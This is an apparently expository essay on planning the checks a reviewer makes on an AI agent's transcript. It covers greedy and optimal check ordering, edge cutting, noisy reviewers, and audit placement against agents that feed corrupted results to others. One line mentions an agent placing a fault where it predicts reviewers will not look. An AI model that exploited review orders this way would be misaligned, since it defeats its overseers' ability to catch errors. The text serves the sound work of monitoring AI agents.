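| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 8.0 | 3.467 | 4.533 |

The best plan is to check seven blocks in this order, reject at the first fault, and accept without checking block 1 if all seven are clean. The chance of a fault in block 1 is then about 0.5%, so the expected loss from accepting is 0.498, just less than the loss incurred by checking it. The plan's average loss, including the checks, is 3.47, compared with 8 for the greedy rule.

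Experimental evidence suggests that this matters for software. In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a program that decides, before an agent acts on something it remembers, whether to verify the memory, go ahead or decline. When the program looked one check ahead, it approved only 17% of the safe actions. When it also considered pairs of checks, it approved all of them. Neither version approved a harmful action. The average cost of checks rose from 0.06 to 1.21, so the first version had mostly declined without checking. These figures come from simulated tasks, at settings chosen for the program. Considering pairs wouldn't be enough for the forecast, where the first two checks together are still worth nothing.

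Tolpin and Shimony (2009), in *Semi-Myopic Sensing Plans for Value Optimization*, found the same weakness when a program had to choose between items using noisy measurements. They let the program value several measurements of one item as a batch. With two items, this improved the result by 0.15 to 0.30, out of a possible 0.5, in 11 of 16 settings and did little or nothing in the other five. The program did best when it made one measurement from the best batch and then recalculated, and did poorly when it carried out the whole batch.

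Looking only one step ahead isn't always a mistake. Heckerman and colleagues cite a 1968 study of a program for diagnosing congenital heart disease, in which the one-step rule did not significantly reduce accuracy.

### State checks and queues of transcripts

State checks are more useful for deciding whether to accept the work than for finding a fault, because acceptance doesn't require knowing which block is to blame. At the same rate per minute, a 20-minute state check adds 2 to the loss. If the reviewer makes step checks on blocks 7, 6 and 8, and then one state check after block 5, the total expected loss is $1.40 + 0.86 \times 2 = 3.12$, slightly less than the 3.47 above. This plan also avoids rejecting sound work over an error that the agent repaired. A perfect check of the finished forecast would reduce the total to 2, but nobody can make one until the sales figures are in.

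When several transcripts are waiting, spreading the checks evenly can waste all of them. Suppose a team has seven such forecasts and time for 14 checks. Two checks on each forecast would be worth nothing, while seven checks on each of two forecasts would be worth $2 \times 7.6 = 15.2$, with the other five rejected unread. Frazier and Powell (2010), in *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information*, similarly report that when someone has to pick the best of many identical-looking options, it is often better to ignore some of them completely. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) describes a related rule for factories from W. Edwards Deming, who argued that under certain conditions the cheapest policy is to inspect either every incoming part or none.

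### Stakes that differ by block

So far every fault has cost the same. Suppose instead that a leaky evaluation split would lead the company to order far too much stock, while a fault in the summary would be embarrassing but easy to correct. Each block's share of the expected loss is then the chance of a fault there times the loss it would cause:

| Block | Chance of a fault | Loss if accepted | Expected loss |
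|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Load data | 0.004 | 100 | 0.4 |
| 2. Parse dates | 0.006 | 100 | 0.6 |
| 3. Remove duplicates | 0.010 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 4. Drop incomplete records | 0.020 | 100 | 2.0 |
| 5. Join prices | 0.020 | 100 | 2.0 |
| 6. Choose the evaluation split | 0.040 | 200 | 8.0 |
| 7. Fit and score the model | 0.080 | 50 | 4.0 |
| 8. Write the summary | 0.020 | 20 | 0.4 |

Block 6 now comes before block 7, although it is half as likely to be faulty. Accepting without checks would carry a loss of 18.4, and checking these two blocks removes 12 of that, leaving 6.4. Rejecting carries a loss of 8, so two checks are now enough to make accepting the better choice. The summary drops from a tie for third place to a tie for last, and with each check counted as a loss of 0.5, the reviewer should leave it unread.

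Wang, Wang and colleagues kept the action and the evidence the same and changed only the size of the loss. Their program verified 0% of low-stakes cases, 16% of medium-stakes cases and 63% of high-stakes cases. At high stakes it never went ahead with a harmful action, while a version that ignored the losses had a harmful-action rate of 64%.

Irreversible actions also change when a check should happen. Suppose the agent uses its forecast to place an order with a supplier. Rejecting the forecast after the order has gone out won't undo the order, so a check that could have prevented the loss may by then be worth almost nothing. The agent should therefore pause before ordering, and the reviewer should follow the arrows on the map back from the order and check the blocks it relies on. The reviewer can check blocks that affect only the summary later.

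However, very high stakes don't always justify more checking. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that the order is wrong, cancelling it costs 10 whether or not it is wrong, and a check that costs 0.5 gives the right verdict nine times out of ten. By Wang, Wang and colleagues' formula, the check is worth making if a wrong order would cost between about 17 and 345. Below that range, the agent should go ahead without checking. Above it, the 2.7% chance that the order is wrong despite a clean result is too great a risk, so the agent should cancel without checking or find a more reliable check.

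### Reviews that also improve the agent

The seven-check plan adds to the bias in a team's fault records, because reviewers never open block 1 and open block 2 only if six other blocks are clean.

A check has additional value if later reviews will use the results. Suppose opening block 1 improves the probabilities enough to save 0.02 in each of the next 50 reviews. That adds 1 to its value, twice its price, so the reviewer should open it after all. Chen and colleagues apply the same idea to a phone support program that hasn't yet learned which symptoms go with which causes. The program asks some customers more exploratory questions than their own problems require, which improves its diagnoses for later customers.

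### Where the losses come from

The reviewer needs to express all the losses in one unit, and minutes of work are often suitable. In the forecast, a five-minute check is a loss of 0.5, so rejecting sound work is as bad as losing 100 minutes of the reviewer's time, and accepting faulty work is as bad as losing nearly 17 hours.

People who can't state a loss may still be able to say at what risk they would act. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. He treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A manager who would send back a forecast once the chance of a fault reached 9% treats a faulty forecast as about ten times as bad as a needless rejection.

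The same calculation can show that a threshold is badly chosen. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that a medical agent should hand over to a person when its chance of success falls below 0.9, and a summarizing agent below 0.5. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives the best threshold as 1 minus the ratio of the cost of the person's labour to the cost of an error. The suggested thresholds therefore imply that a bad summary costs twice as much as the person's labour and a medical error ten times as much, which seems far too low for many medical errors.

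The cost of rejecting depends on what replaces the work. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) studies programs that predict when an agent is failing and restart it. In a mathematical example, a monitor with 90% accuracy can lower the success rate by 5 points or raise it by 35, depending only on how often the new attempt succeeds. The example above assumed that any replacement would be sound. If the agent instead reran the task with the same 0.2 chance of a fault and no further review, rejecting the work unread would cost $8 + 20 = 28$, more than the 20 from accepting it, and the check on block 7 would have value by itself.

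Checks can also become more expensive during the day. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who becomes less reliable with each additional case, so an unnecessary check also makes later mistakes more likely. (A later section covers reviewers who miss faults.)

### The objection that the losses are invented

Nobody knows whether the loss from a faulty forecast is 100, 60 or 300, and a calculation to three decimal places can make a guess look like a measurement. But giving every transcript the same number of checks also implies a loss. With the fault probabilities above, checking the two most likely blocks and accepting if both are clean is the best plan only if the loss from accepting a faulty forecast is between 11.5 and 21.5, or about two to three and a half hours of a reviewer's time. That quota is wrong for a company that would lose a month's stock, and the mistake is easier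 to notice when someone has written the loss down. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also points out that if every action gets the same depth of review, the work grows in proportion to the number of actions.

This reply depends on the fault probabilities, so it is weaker when those are guesses too. Still, the losses often don't need to be precise. If the loss from accepting a faulty forecast were 50 instead of 100, the reviewer should check six blocks instead of seven, and if it were 200, all eight. The order stays the same. A reviewer can try a few plausible losses and argue about the exact figure only if the plan changes. Wang, Wang and colleagues recommend documenting and auditing any losses that people set by hand, because a wrong figure shifts the threshold for going ahead without anyone noticing.

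## How far choosing one check at a time falls short of the best plan

The greedy rule worked well for the engineer looking for the fault in the forecast but failed badly for the reviewer who had to accept or reject the forecast, because only in the reviewer's case could one check make another more useful.

The engineer loses almost nothing by choosing one check at a time. Always taking the check with the most information per minute means doing step checks in order of suspicion, which takes 13 minutes on average, and no other plan is faster. State checks don't help because, at any point in the search, the engineer can expect to finish with step checks in less time than a single state check takes. If the engineer counted checks instead of minutes, choosing the most informative check each time would take an average of 2.65 checks, 4% more than the best plan's 2.55.

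### Checks that never become more valuable

Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, describe a property that makes greedy choices safe. Write $\psi$ for the results so far, $\psi'$ for the same results plus some later ones, and $\Delta(c \mid \psi)$ for the expected benefit of making check $c$ next. The benefit is adaptive submodular if, for every check and every such pair of results,

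$$\Delta(c \mid \psi) \ge \Delta(c \mid \psi')$$

In words, a check is never expected to be worth more after further results are in.

Whether this holds depends on how one measures the benefit. It doesn't hold for information in bits. In the forecast, a step check on block 6 is worth 0.72 bits at the start and 0.92 bits once block 7 has proved clean. It does hold for the amount of probability that a check rules out. Take the explanations that are still possible, with their original probabilities. Let $a$ be the total for those under which the check would fail, and $b$ the total for those under which it would pass. A failure rules out $b$ and a pass rules out $a$, so the expected amount is

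$$\Delta = \frac{a}{a+b}\,b + \frac{b}{a+b}\,a = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

For block 6 this is $2(0.2)(0.8)/1 = 0.32$ at the start and $2(0.2)(0.4)/0.6 = 0.27$ after block 7 is found to be clean. This value cannot rise, because the formula grows with both $a$ and $b$, and new results can only remove explanations from each.

Generalized binary search always makes the check that rules out the most probability. For error-free pass-or-fail checks that take equally long, this is also the check that maximizes information gain, since the most even split is best by both measures, so any guarantee for one method also applies to the other.

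The reason greedy choices do well under this property takes only a few lines. Suppose the best plan would rule out the remaining wrong explanations, with total probability $R$, in $k$ more checks. None of those checks can be worth more later than it is now, so their present values add up to at least $R$, and at least one of them is worth $R/k$ or more. The greedy rule takes a check at least that good. After $k$ greedy checks, the expected remainder is at most

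$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{k}\right)^k R < \tfrac{1}{e} R \approx 0.37 R$$

A reviewer who chooses one check at a time can expect to rule out at least 63% as much as the best plan would with the same number of checks. If each probability estimate is between 0.71 and 1.41 times the true value, Golovin and Krause's result still guarantees at least 39%.

### A bound of 4.9, and what happened to its proof

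An engineer who has to name the exact block can't stop at 63%. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, gave a bound for this case. With error-free checks, and $p_{\min}$ for the probability of the least likely explanation, the expected cost of the greedy rule is at most

$$\ln\frac{1}{p_{\min}} + 1$$

times that of the best plan. In the forecast $p_{\min}$ is 0.02, so the bound is 4.9.

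The proof is faulty. The argument above controls the average remainder, which can be tiny even when a few unlucky searches are far from finished. Golovin and Krause later replaced the general theorem behind the bound with a weaker one that squares the bound, giving 24 for the forecast. Harris and Nagarajan (2024), in *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover*, showed that the weaker theorem is also false.

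Harris and Nagarajan's counterexample can be retold as a reviewer's search for one document that confirms a figure. Each of four boxes has a 28% chance of containing such a document. Search A covers boxes 1 and 2, search B covers boxes 3 and 4, and search C covers boxes 1 and 3. Each search takes 1 unit of time, and a slower source that never fails takes 3.6. The three searches look equally good at first, so a greedy reviewer may start with C, and a slight change in the times makes C the strict first choice. If C finds nothing, the reviewer still has to do both A and B to cover the other two boxes. Starting with C takes 2.88 units on average, while the best plan skips C and takes 2.50. The ratio is 1.15, but it should be exactly 1 according to both theorems. Harris and Nagarajan also found a case with a ratio of 1.3 by computer search.

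This example isn't about naming a fault, so the bound of 4.9 may still be true for the forecast, but it needs a different proof. *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan, 2022) proves a bound of $4(1 + \ln(n-1))$ for $n$ equally likely explanations, even when checks differ in cost, which gives 11.8 for eight blocks. For unequal probabilities, Golovin and Krause cite proofs from 1999 and 2004 of a bound proportional to $\ln(1/p_{\min})$.

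All these figures are far above the forecast's 1.00 and 1.04 because they have to hold for every possible collection of checks, including the worst. Collections with high ratios do exist. *A Tight Analysis of Greedy Yields Subexponential Time Approximation* (2019) shows that with $n$ equally likely explanations, the worst ratio is $\log n / \log C$ up to a constant factor, where $C$ is the average number of checks in the best plan. Greedy choices can therefore fall furthest short of the best plan, in relative terms, when that plan is very short. With 1,000 explanations, the expression is 3 if the best plan averages 10 checks and 1.1 if it averages 500.

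A cleverer general method wouldn't help much in the worst case. Golovin and colleagues cite a proof that finding a plan within a factor that grows more slowly than $\log n$ is NP-hard, so probably no fast method can do it for every set of checks.

### When the reviewer needs only part of the answer

The guarantees so far assume that the reviewer wants to identify the exact fault. Often the reviewer only needs its category, and then both greedy rules can fail. Golovin and colleagues construct an example of each rule failing.

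Suppose a failed run has 100 equally suspect blocks, exactly one of which is faulty. Only block 100 ran on a supplier's software, and the reviewer only has to decide whether the supplier or the company's own engineers should fix the problem. One step check on block 100 is enough to decide. But generalized binary search chooses checks by counting the explanations they separate, and a step check on any block separates one explanation from the other 99, so all 100 checks tie. A reviewer who breaks the ties by starting at block 1 and working up makes about 50 checks on average, and one who breaks them at random makes about 34. With $n$ blocks, the first reviewer makes about $n/2$ times as many checks on average as the best plan.

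Measuring entropy over the two categories fixes this example, because only the check on block 100 removes all the uncertainty about who is responsible. But the same measure fails when checks are useful only in combination. Suppose 64 blocks are equally suspect and the reviewer has a fault-tracing tool. The tool answers six yes-or-no questions, each about whether the fault is in a particular half of the blocks, and the six answers together identify the block. But the reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that the tool is set to reverse all its answers. Looking up the setting counts as one check.

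- Best plan: look up the setting, then ask the six questions, for 7 checks.
- Greedy information gain: looking up the setting reveals nothing about the fault, and the first answer reveals nothing without the setting. A step check on one block is worth 0.12 bits, so the reviewer makes step checks, 32.5 on average.

With 1,024 blocks, the best plan needs 11 checks and the greedy rule needs about 512. A greedy rule based on the value of information fails in the same way, since neither the setting nor a single answer changes the decision. Golovin and colleagues prove that both rules can need at least $n/(4\log_2 n)$ times as many checks as the best plan, where $n$ counts each block with each setting as a separate explanation, so 64 blocks give $n = 128$. The accept-or-reject example in the previous section is a milder case of the same problem, because no step check there had any value by itself.

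### Cutting the links between explanations

Golovin and colleagues' remedy is to count pairs of explanations. Draw a link between every two explanations that call for different decisions, and give it the weight

$$w(h, h') = P(h)\,P(h')$$

A result cuts a link if it rules out at least one of the two explanations the link connects. Under the edge-cutting rule, the reviewer always makes the check with the largest expected weight of newly cut links per unit of effort. The reviewer stops when no links remain, because every explanation still possible then leads to the same decision.

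This works in both examples. With the supplier's software, the only links are the 99 between block 100 and each other block. A step check on block 100 cuts all of them whatever its result, while a step check on any other block cuts 2% on average. With the fault-tracing tool, looking up the setting rules out half the explanations and thereby cuts 75% of the links, compared with under 5% for a step check. The lookup removes many of the pairs that the reviewer will eventually have to tell apart, even though it reveals nothing about the fault yet.

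In the accept-or-reject example, the links connect "no fault" to each of the eight possible faults. A step check on block 7 cuts 45% of the links' total weight, so the rule makes that check first, even though the check's value of information is zero. It then checks the remaining blocks, from most to least suspect, until it finds a fault or has found all eight blocks clean. The expected loss, including the checks, is 3.467, compared with 3.465 for the best plan with step checks.

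That close result is partly luck, because the edge-cutting rule doesn't weigh the value of certainty against the loss added by the checks. If each check added 1.2 to the loss instead of 0.5, the rule would still go through all eight blocks, for an expected loss of 8.3, compared with 8 for rejecting the forecast unread. A reviewer could sensibly use edge cutting to order the checks and the stopping rule from the previous section to decide when to stop.

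Golovin and colleagues stated that edge cutting takes at most $2\ln(1/p_{\min}) + 1$ times as much checking as the best plan, but their proof relied on the faulty theorem. Edge cutting appears to meet the conditions of Al-Thani and colleagues' theorem, which would give a bound of $4(1 + 2\ln(1/p_{\min}))$. For the 100 blocks, this bound is about 41, while the actual ratio is 1.

### Checks that are noisy or go wrong together

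Suppose the reviewer compares several blocks with an old spreadsheet. If the spreadsheet is wrong, several verdicts will be wrong for the same reason. Golovin and colleagues handle this by splitting each explanation. "Fault in block 6, spreadsheet right" and "fault in block 6, spreadsheet wrong" become separate entries, with no link between them because they lead to the same decision. Each entry then predicts every result exactly, and the edge-cutting rule works as before.

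The list can become very long. If each of 20 checks can go wrong independently, every explanation splits into about a million entries, and $p_{\min}$ shrinks accordingly. For such cases Golovin and colleagues built a faster approximation, EffECXtive, which replaces the full list of links with

$$1 - \sum_i P(h_i)^2$$

The approximation picks the check expected to most reduce the chance that two independent draws from the reviewer's current beliefs would disagree.

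One experiment compared EffECXtive with other ways of choosing questions. It used simulated people who chose between lotteries, and the task was to infer from their noisy answers which of four economic theories described each person. Generalized binary search and the greedy value of information did significantly worse than picking questions at random. Information gain beat random choice, and EffECXtive beat information gain. When the theories' parameters were also uncertain, information gain came out marginally ahead. Information gain may therefore be a reasonable default despite the examples built to defeat it, though results from lotteries may not carry over to transcripts.

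Chen, Hassani and Krause (2016), in *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests*, deal with noise by weakening links instead of cutting them. Multiplying a link's weight by the probability of the result under each of its two explanations can favour useless checks. In their example, three explanations have probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and the first two lead to the same decision. A coin toss reduces the total weight of the links by 0.18, because each result has probability one half. An error-free check that shows whether the first explanation is true reduces it by 0.112. Chen and colleagues therefore compare each result with the most likely result under the same explanation, and subtract a correction so that a coin toss scores zero.

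For pass-or-fail checks, their method is guaranteed to need at most a certain multiple of the number of checks used by a plan that achieves a somewhat lower error rate. That multiple grows with the logarithm of the number of explanations. The guarantee assumes that errors on different checks are independent and that a check's chance of being wrong doesn't depend on what the truth is. Reviewers probably violate the second assumption, since overlooking a real fault is easier than seeing one that isn't there.

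Chen and colleagues also cite a result that choosing checks by plain information gain is near-optimal if the check results are independent of one another given the true answer to the reviewer's question. If the question is which block is faulty, checks with unrelated errors meet this condition, but comparisons with the same doubtful spreadsheet or answers from a tool whose setting is unknown do not.

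### Planning every check in advance

For some problems, the reviewer can compute the best plan. Krause and Guestrin show how to do this when the dependencies form a chain, with each block's output depending only on the one before. For a transcript, the chain tracks whether the output is right after each block, and the available checks are state checks. A block can spoil a right output or repair a wrong one, each with some probability. This model is more realistic than half-splitting, which allows only one fault and no repairs.

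The method works because a state check divides the chain. Once the reviewer knows whether the output after block 20 is right, nothing before block 20 adds any information about what comes after it, so the two parts become separate problems. Suppose the reviewer commits to a fixed set of checks in advance, at one unit of budget each. Let $L_{a:b}(k)$ be the best expected benefit for the blocks between $a$ and $b$ with $k$ checks to spend, given checks at both ends. Then

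$$L_{a:b}(k) = \max\Big\{L_{a:b}(0),\; \max_{a<j<b}\big[R_j - C_j + L_{a:j}(0) + L_{j:b}(k-1)\big]\Big\}$$

where $R_j$ is the expected benefit at block $j$ itself and $C_j$ is the penalty for checking there. The formula treats $j$ as the earliest check between $a$ and $b$, which is why the stretch before it gets no budget. A program fills in the values for zero checks, then one, then two, and so on. For 64 blocks and ten checks, this takes about 440,000 evaluations, whereas there are 151 billion possible sets of ten.

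A reviewer can usually do better by choosing each check after seeing the last result. Krause and Guestrin solve this version too. For each possible result, the program must consider every way of dividing the remaining checks between the two sides, but the computation still grows manageably with the length of the chain. Unlike a greedy rule, the plan accounts for checks that are useful only together.

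The method works only when the total benefit is a sum over blocks, as it is when the reviewer decides separately whether to keep or redo each output. Step checks also don't fit the method neatly, because a pass doesn't show whether the block's output is right and so doesn't divide the chain.

Exact planning becomes very hard on only slightly richer graphs. Krause and Guestrin prove that choosing the best set of checks is NP^PP-complete on polytrees, which are networks of arrows with at most one route between any two points, ignoring the arrows' direction. Researchers believe NP^PP-complete problems are much harder than the usual hard planning problems. Even calculating the value of a given set of checks is intractable in general when one hidden cause has many separate symptoms. A single mistaken assumption about currency that affects dozens of otherwise unconnected blocks would have this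 structure.

These results concern how the computation grows with the number of blocks, so they don't rule out exact planning for a short transcript. With eight blocks, a computer can try every possibility. In a longer transcript, it helps to look for a few checks that would reduce the rest to chains. For example, the forecast becomes a chain once the reviewer has checked the price table, and the exact method then applies to the remaining state checks. Krause and Guestrin also extend their method to trees with few leaves, which may cover an agent that splits its work into two or three independent parts. When dozens of parts share inputs, a greedy rule is probably the practical choice.

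### BRA-Audit: greedy placement on a branching map

*BRA-Audit* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a greedy rule to place checks on a dependency map while several agents work together. Each node on the map is an output, such as a message or a tool result. At a chosen node, an auditor reads everything that led to it, back to the previous audit on each branch. If the auditor finds no problem, later audits can take that node's output as given. Otherwise the system undoes the affected work and repeats it.

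Each output $u$ gets a weight for the harm it could do while unchecked:

$$w(u) = \text{audit gap}(u) \times (1 + \text{number of later outputs that depend on } u)$$

The audit gap is the number of rounds since an auditor last checked the agent that produced $u$. The total exposure adds up, for every node $v$, the weights of all the outputs that can reach $v$ without passing through an audit:

$$J(S) = \sum_v \; \sum_{u \,\in\, \text{unchecked context of } v} w(u)$$

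where $S$ is the set of audited nodes. BRA-Audit adds the audit that reduces $J$ the most, recalculates, and repeats until it has used its budget.

On a chain of eight nodes with equal audit gaps, the weights are 8, 7, 6 and so on down to 1. An audit after node $j$ removes the first $j$ weights from each of the $8 - j$ later contexts:

| First audit after node | Reduction with BRA-Audit's weights | Reduction with equal weights |
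|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90 | 12 |
| 3 | 105 | 15 |
| 4 | 104 | 16 |
| 5 | 90 | 15 |

BRA-Audit's weights put the first audit after node 3, while equal weights would put it after node 4. The shift is small because early errors already count repeatedly in the sum. With a budget of two audits on this chain, greedy placement keeps node 3 and adds node 5, for a total reduction of 132. Auditing after nodes 2 and 5 would give 135, so greedy placement loses about 2%.

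To test the system, Wang and colleagues made 20% of the agents feed false claims or corrupted results to the others. The tasks were coordination problems on networks (AgentsNet), 150 logic questions converted into work for several agents (BBH), and open-ended research proposals. They compared BRA-Audit with several other safeguards, including two expensive ones, PeerGuard and Multi-Agent Debate:

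| Score | AgentsNet | BBH | Research proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.816 | 0.920 | 0.897 |
| Attack, no safeguard | 0.441 | 0.393 | 0.377 |
| Attack, BRA-Audit | 0.821 | 0.860 | 0.902 |
| Attack, PeerGuard | 0.836 | 0.887 | 0.908 |
| Attack, Multi-Agent Debate | 0.866 | 0.933 | 0.925 |

BRA-Audit used 17.2% to 40.6% fewer tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) than the two token-heavy methods, but scored slightly lower than both in every test. Its advantage over TrinityGuard, which used about as many tokens as BRA-Audit, was less consistent. They tied on BBH, and BRA-Audit was ahead by 0.06 on AgentsNet and 0.09 on the research proposals.

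The best evidence for the placement rule itself is a comparison with random placement in which both methods audited 40% of the candidate nodes. BRA-Audit scored 0.860 on BBH, against 0.820 for random placement, and 0.902 against 0.821 on the research proposals. Both parts of the weight seem to contribute. Removing the audit gap lowered the AgentsNet score to 0.758, and removing the count of dependent outputs lowered it to 0.793.

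Auditing more nodes also produced more false alarms. In runs without any attack, auditing 40% of the nodes produced a false alarm in about 5% of the logic questions and 6% of the research tasks. Auditing every node increased these rates to 12% and 16%.

All the auditors were language models, so the savings are in tokens and may not carry over to human minutes. Part of the benefit comes from catching errors while the agents are still working, which leaves less to redo. Someone reviewing a finished transcript doesn't get this benefit.

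The weights also leave out how likely each output is to be wrong. A reviewer with fault probabilities could use them in place of the audit gap. In the forecast, the first audit would then come after block 5, where the reduction is 4.7, compared with 4.0 after block 4. Nearly all of the difference comes from the price table, which bypasses block 4.

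## Allowing for reviewers who miss faults, and testing one order against another

So far, we have assumed that a reviewer who opens the faulty block always sees the fault, but real reviewers often miss it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people oversee a coding agent that sometimes returned code with a defect that the supplied tests didn't catch. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functionality, but participants fixed the defect in just 28 of 71 such tasks (39%). Of the misses with a confidence rating, 79% were rated 4 or 5 out of 5, so a reviewer who feels sure may still have missed something.

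The detection probability, $q$, also varies a lot. In the same study, it ranged from 8% to 75% between tasks, and from 17% for beginners to 57% for advanced programmers. Larger errors are easier to see. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 29% of planted two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors.

### Which block to check next

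Let $p_i$ be the current probability that the fault is in block $i$, $q_i$ the detection probability there, and $t_i$ the minutes that a step check takes. The reviewer should next check the block with the highest

$$\frac{p_i\,q_i}{t_i}$$

This is the chance of finding the fault per minute. Lidbetter (2025), in *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games*, credits the rule to David Blackwell, whose solution appeared in a 1964 paper by Matula, and to Black, who found it independently in 1965. If the check comes back clean, Bayes' rule lowers the block's probability without ruling it out:

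$$p_i \;\to\; \frac{p_i(1-q_i)}{1-p_i q_i}$$

The rule chooses one check at a time, but no other order has a shorter expected search time. Suppose two neighbouring checks in a plan are on different blocks. Check A takes $s$ minutes and has a chance $a$ of being the one that finds the fault, and check B takes $t$ minutes and has a chance $b$. Putting B first saves $s$ minutes if B finds the fault and adds $t$ minutes if A does. A should therefore come first if $at > bs$, which is the same as $a/s > b/t$. Any plan that breaks this order has neighbouring checks that the reviewer could swap to shorten the expected search time.

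The same argument covers repeat looks. The chance that the $m$th look at block $i$ finds the fault is $p_i(1-q_i)^{m-1}q_i$. This chance shrinks with every look, so a second look never comes before the first in the sorted list.

The proof assumes a single fault, no false alarms, and an independent chance of seeing the fault on each look. It also assumes that the review order does not affect where the fault is. An agent that can predict the order may place a fault accordingly, as the next section discusses.

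Suppose two blocks take equally long to check. Block A has a 0.6 chance of containing the fault but is hard to check, with $q = 0.5$. Block B has a 0.4 chance and $q = 0.9$.

| Look | Chance of finding the fault in A | Chance of finding the fault in B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Second | 0.15 | 0.036 |
| Third | 0.075 | 0.0036 |
| Fourth | 0.0375 | 0.00036 |

The reviewer should start with B, although B is less likely to contain the fault. If B looks clean, the probability that the fault is in A rises to $0.6/(0.6 + 0.04) = 0.94$. The reviewer should then look at A up to four times before returning to B.

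Starting with B instead of A saves an average of only 0.06 checks, or 18 seconds at five minutes a check. The rule matters more when blocks differ widely in how long they take to review or how easy their faults are to spot.

### When to look twice

If all blocks are equally easy to check, a second look at a block with original probability $p$ beats a first look at one with probability $p'$ when

$$p(1-q) > p'$$

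In the sales forecast, block 7 starts at 0.40 and blocks 4, 5 and 8 at 0.10 each. If $q$ is below 0.75, a second look at block 7 should therefore come before a first look at any of those three. If $q$ is 0.5, the second look ties with a first look at block 6.

The table shows how many step checks it takes on average to see the fault in the forecast:

| Order | If $q = 1$ | If $q = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
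| Highest $pq/t$ next | 2.7 | 9.2 |
| Most to least suspect, then repeat | 2.7 | 10.7 |
| Front to back, then repeat | 5.9 | 13.9 |

Missing half the faults adds more work than using the worst of these orders. A reviewer who can raise $q$ easily, for example by rerunning a calculation instead of reading the code, should probably do that before refining the order.

A second look by the same person is often worth less than the formula suggests. Suppose a reviewer has a 90% chance of seeing each fault in the easier half of the possible faults, and a 10% chance of seeing each fault in the harder half. The first look catches 50% of faults on average. Most of the faults it misses are hard, so a second look catches only 18% of the missed faults. In the extreme case, which Chen and colleagues call persistent noise, repeating a check always gives the same answer. It is better to have someone else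 take the second look, or to use a different method.

When reviewers can miss faults, a clean review is also weaker evidence for accepting the work. The reviewer in the earlier example put the chance of a fault at 20% and could accept the forecast only if that chance fell below 9.1%. With $q = 0.5$, the chance is still $0.10/0.90 = 11\%$ even after eight clean step checks. Reading the whole transcript once can justify accepting the forecast only if $q$ is above 0.6.

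Reviewers also see faults that aren't there. The *EduPanel* experts caught 44% of the planted errors overall and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct ratings. If a reviewer with those rates fails a block that had a 10% chance of being faulty, the chance that it is faulty rises to only 33%, so someone should confirm the fault before the search ends.

### Half-splitting with mistaken verdicts

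Half-splitting is more vulnerable to wrong verdicts, because each verdict permanently rules out half of the remaining blocks. With 64 blocks, it takes six state checks. If each verdict has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all six are right is $0.9^6 = 53\%$.

The 90% figure may be optimistic for a difficult state check. In *OpenClawBench* (2026), two people independently labelled 140 agent runs as normal or anomalous and agreed on 118 of them, or 84%. If they were equally accurate and their mistakes were unrelated, each was right about 91% of the time. If they tended to make the same mistakes, they were less accurate than that. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two annotators agreed on 87% of decisions about which types of error a run contained, but chance alone would have produced about 75% agreement, given their Cohen's kappa of only 0.47. The annotators of Who&When also doubted many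 of their own labels.

One remedy is to have three people make every check and take the majority verdict. If their mistakes are independent, each majority is right 97.2% of the time:

$$0.9^3 + 3(0.9^2)(0.1) = 0.972$$

All six majorities are then right $0.972^6 = 84\%$ of the time. But this takes 18 checks, or six hours at 20 minutes each. If the third person votes only when the first two disagree, the total falls to about 13 checks.

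Noisy binary search is more economical because it never discards a block completely:

1. Make a state check at the point that divides the current probability in half.
2. If it fails, multiply the probability of every block up to that point by 0.9 and of every later block by 0.1. If it passes, do the reverse.
3. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and repeat until one block is likely enough to open.

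Suppose the fault is in block 40 of 64, and the reviewer wrongly marks the first check, after block 32, as failed. With ordinary half-splitting, the next five checks all correctly pass, and the reviewer blames block 32. With noisy binary search, the next three checks come after blocks 18, 26 and 30. When all three pass, the probability that the fault is in the second half rises from 10% to 58%, and the search moves to that half.

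At 90% accuracy, a check that splits the probability evenly gives 0.53 bits instead of 1. The search starts with 6 bits of uncertainty and must end with at most about 1.6 to be right 84% of the time, so it needs at least $4.4/0.53 \approx 8$ checks on average. In practice it should take a few more, because the last few blocks rarely split evenly, but still fewer than voting would.

The two multipliers needn't be 0.9 and 0.1. Suppose a reviewer notices 60% of errors and raises a false alarm 5% of the time. A failed check then multiplies the odds of the earlier blocks against the later ones by 12, while a pass multiplies the odds of the later blocks against the earlier ones by only 2.4.

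Voting and noisy binary search don't correct a mistake that every check shares. If nobody on the team can tell a leaky evaluation split from a sound one, every state check after block 6 of the forecast may pass for the same reason. A reviewer who multiplied the probabilities as if those passes were independent would then become confident of the wrong answer.

### How the order affects the reader

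The index treats $q$ as a property of the block, but it may also depend on when the reviewer gets there. The best evidence comes from code review. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, asked 106 people to review a change to five files. Two of the files contained a planted defect. For about half of the participants, these two files swapped places:

| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
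|---|---|---|
| Unhandled corner case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing "break" statement | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The first difference is unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 0.011$), but the second could easily be ($p = 0.35$). Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. About three quarters of them thought a defect's position had not affected whether they found it.

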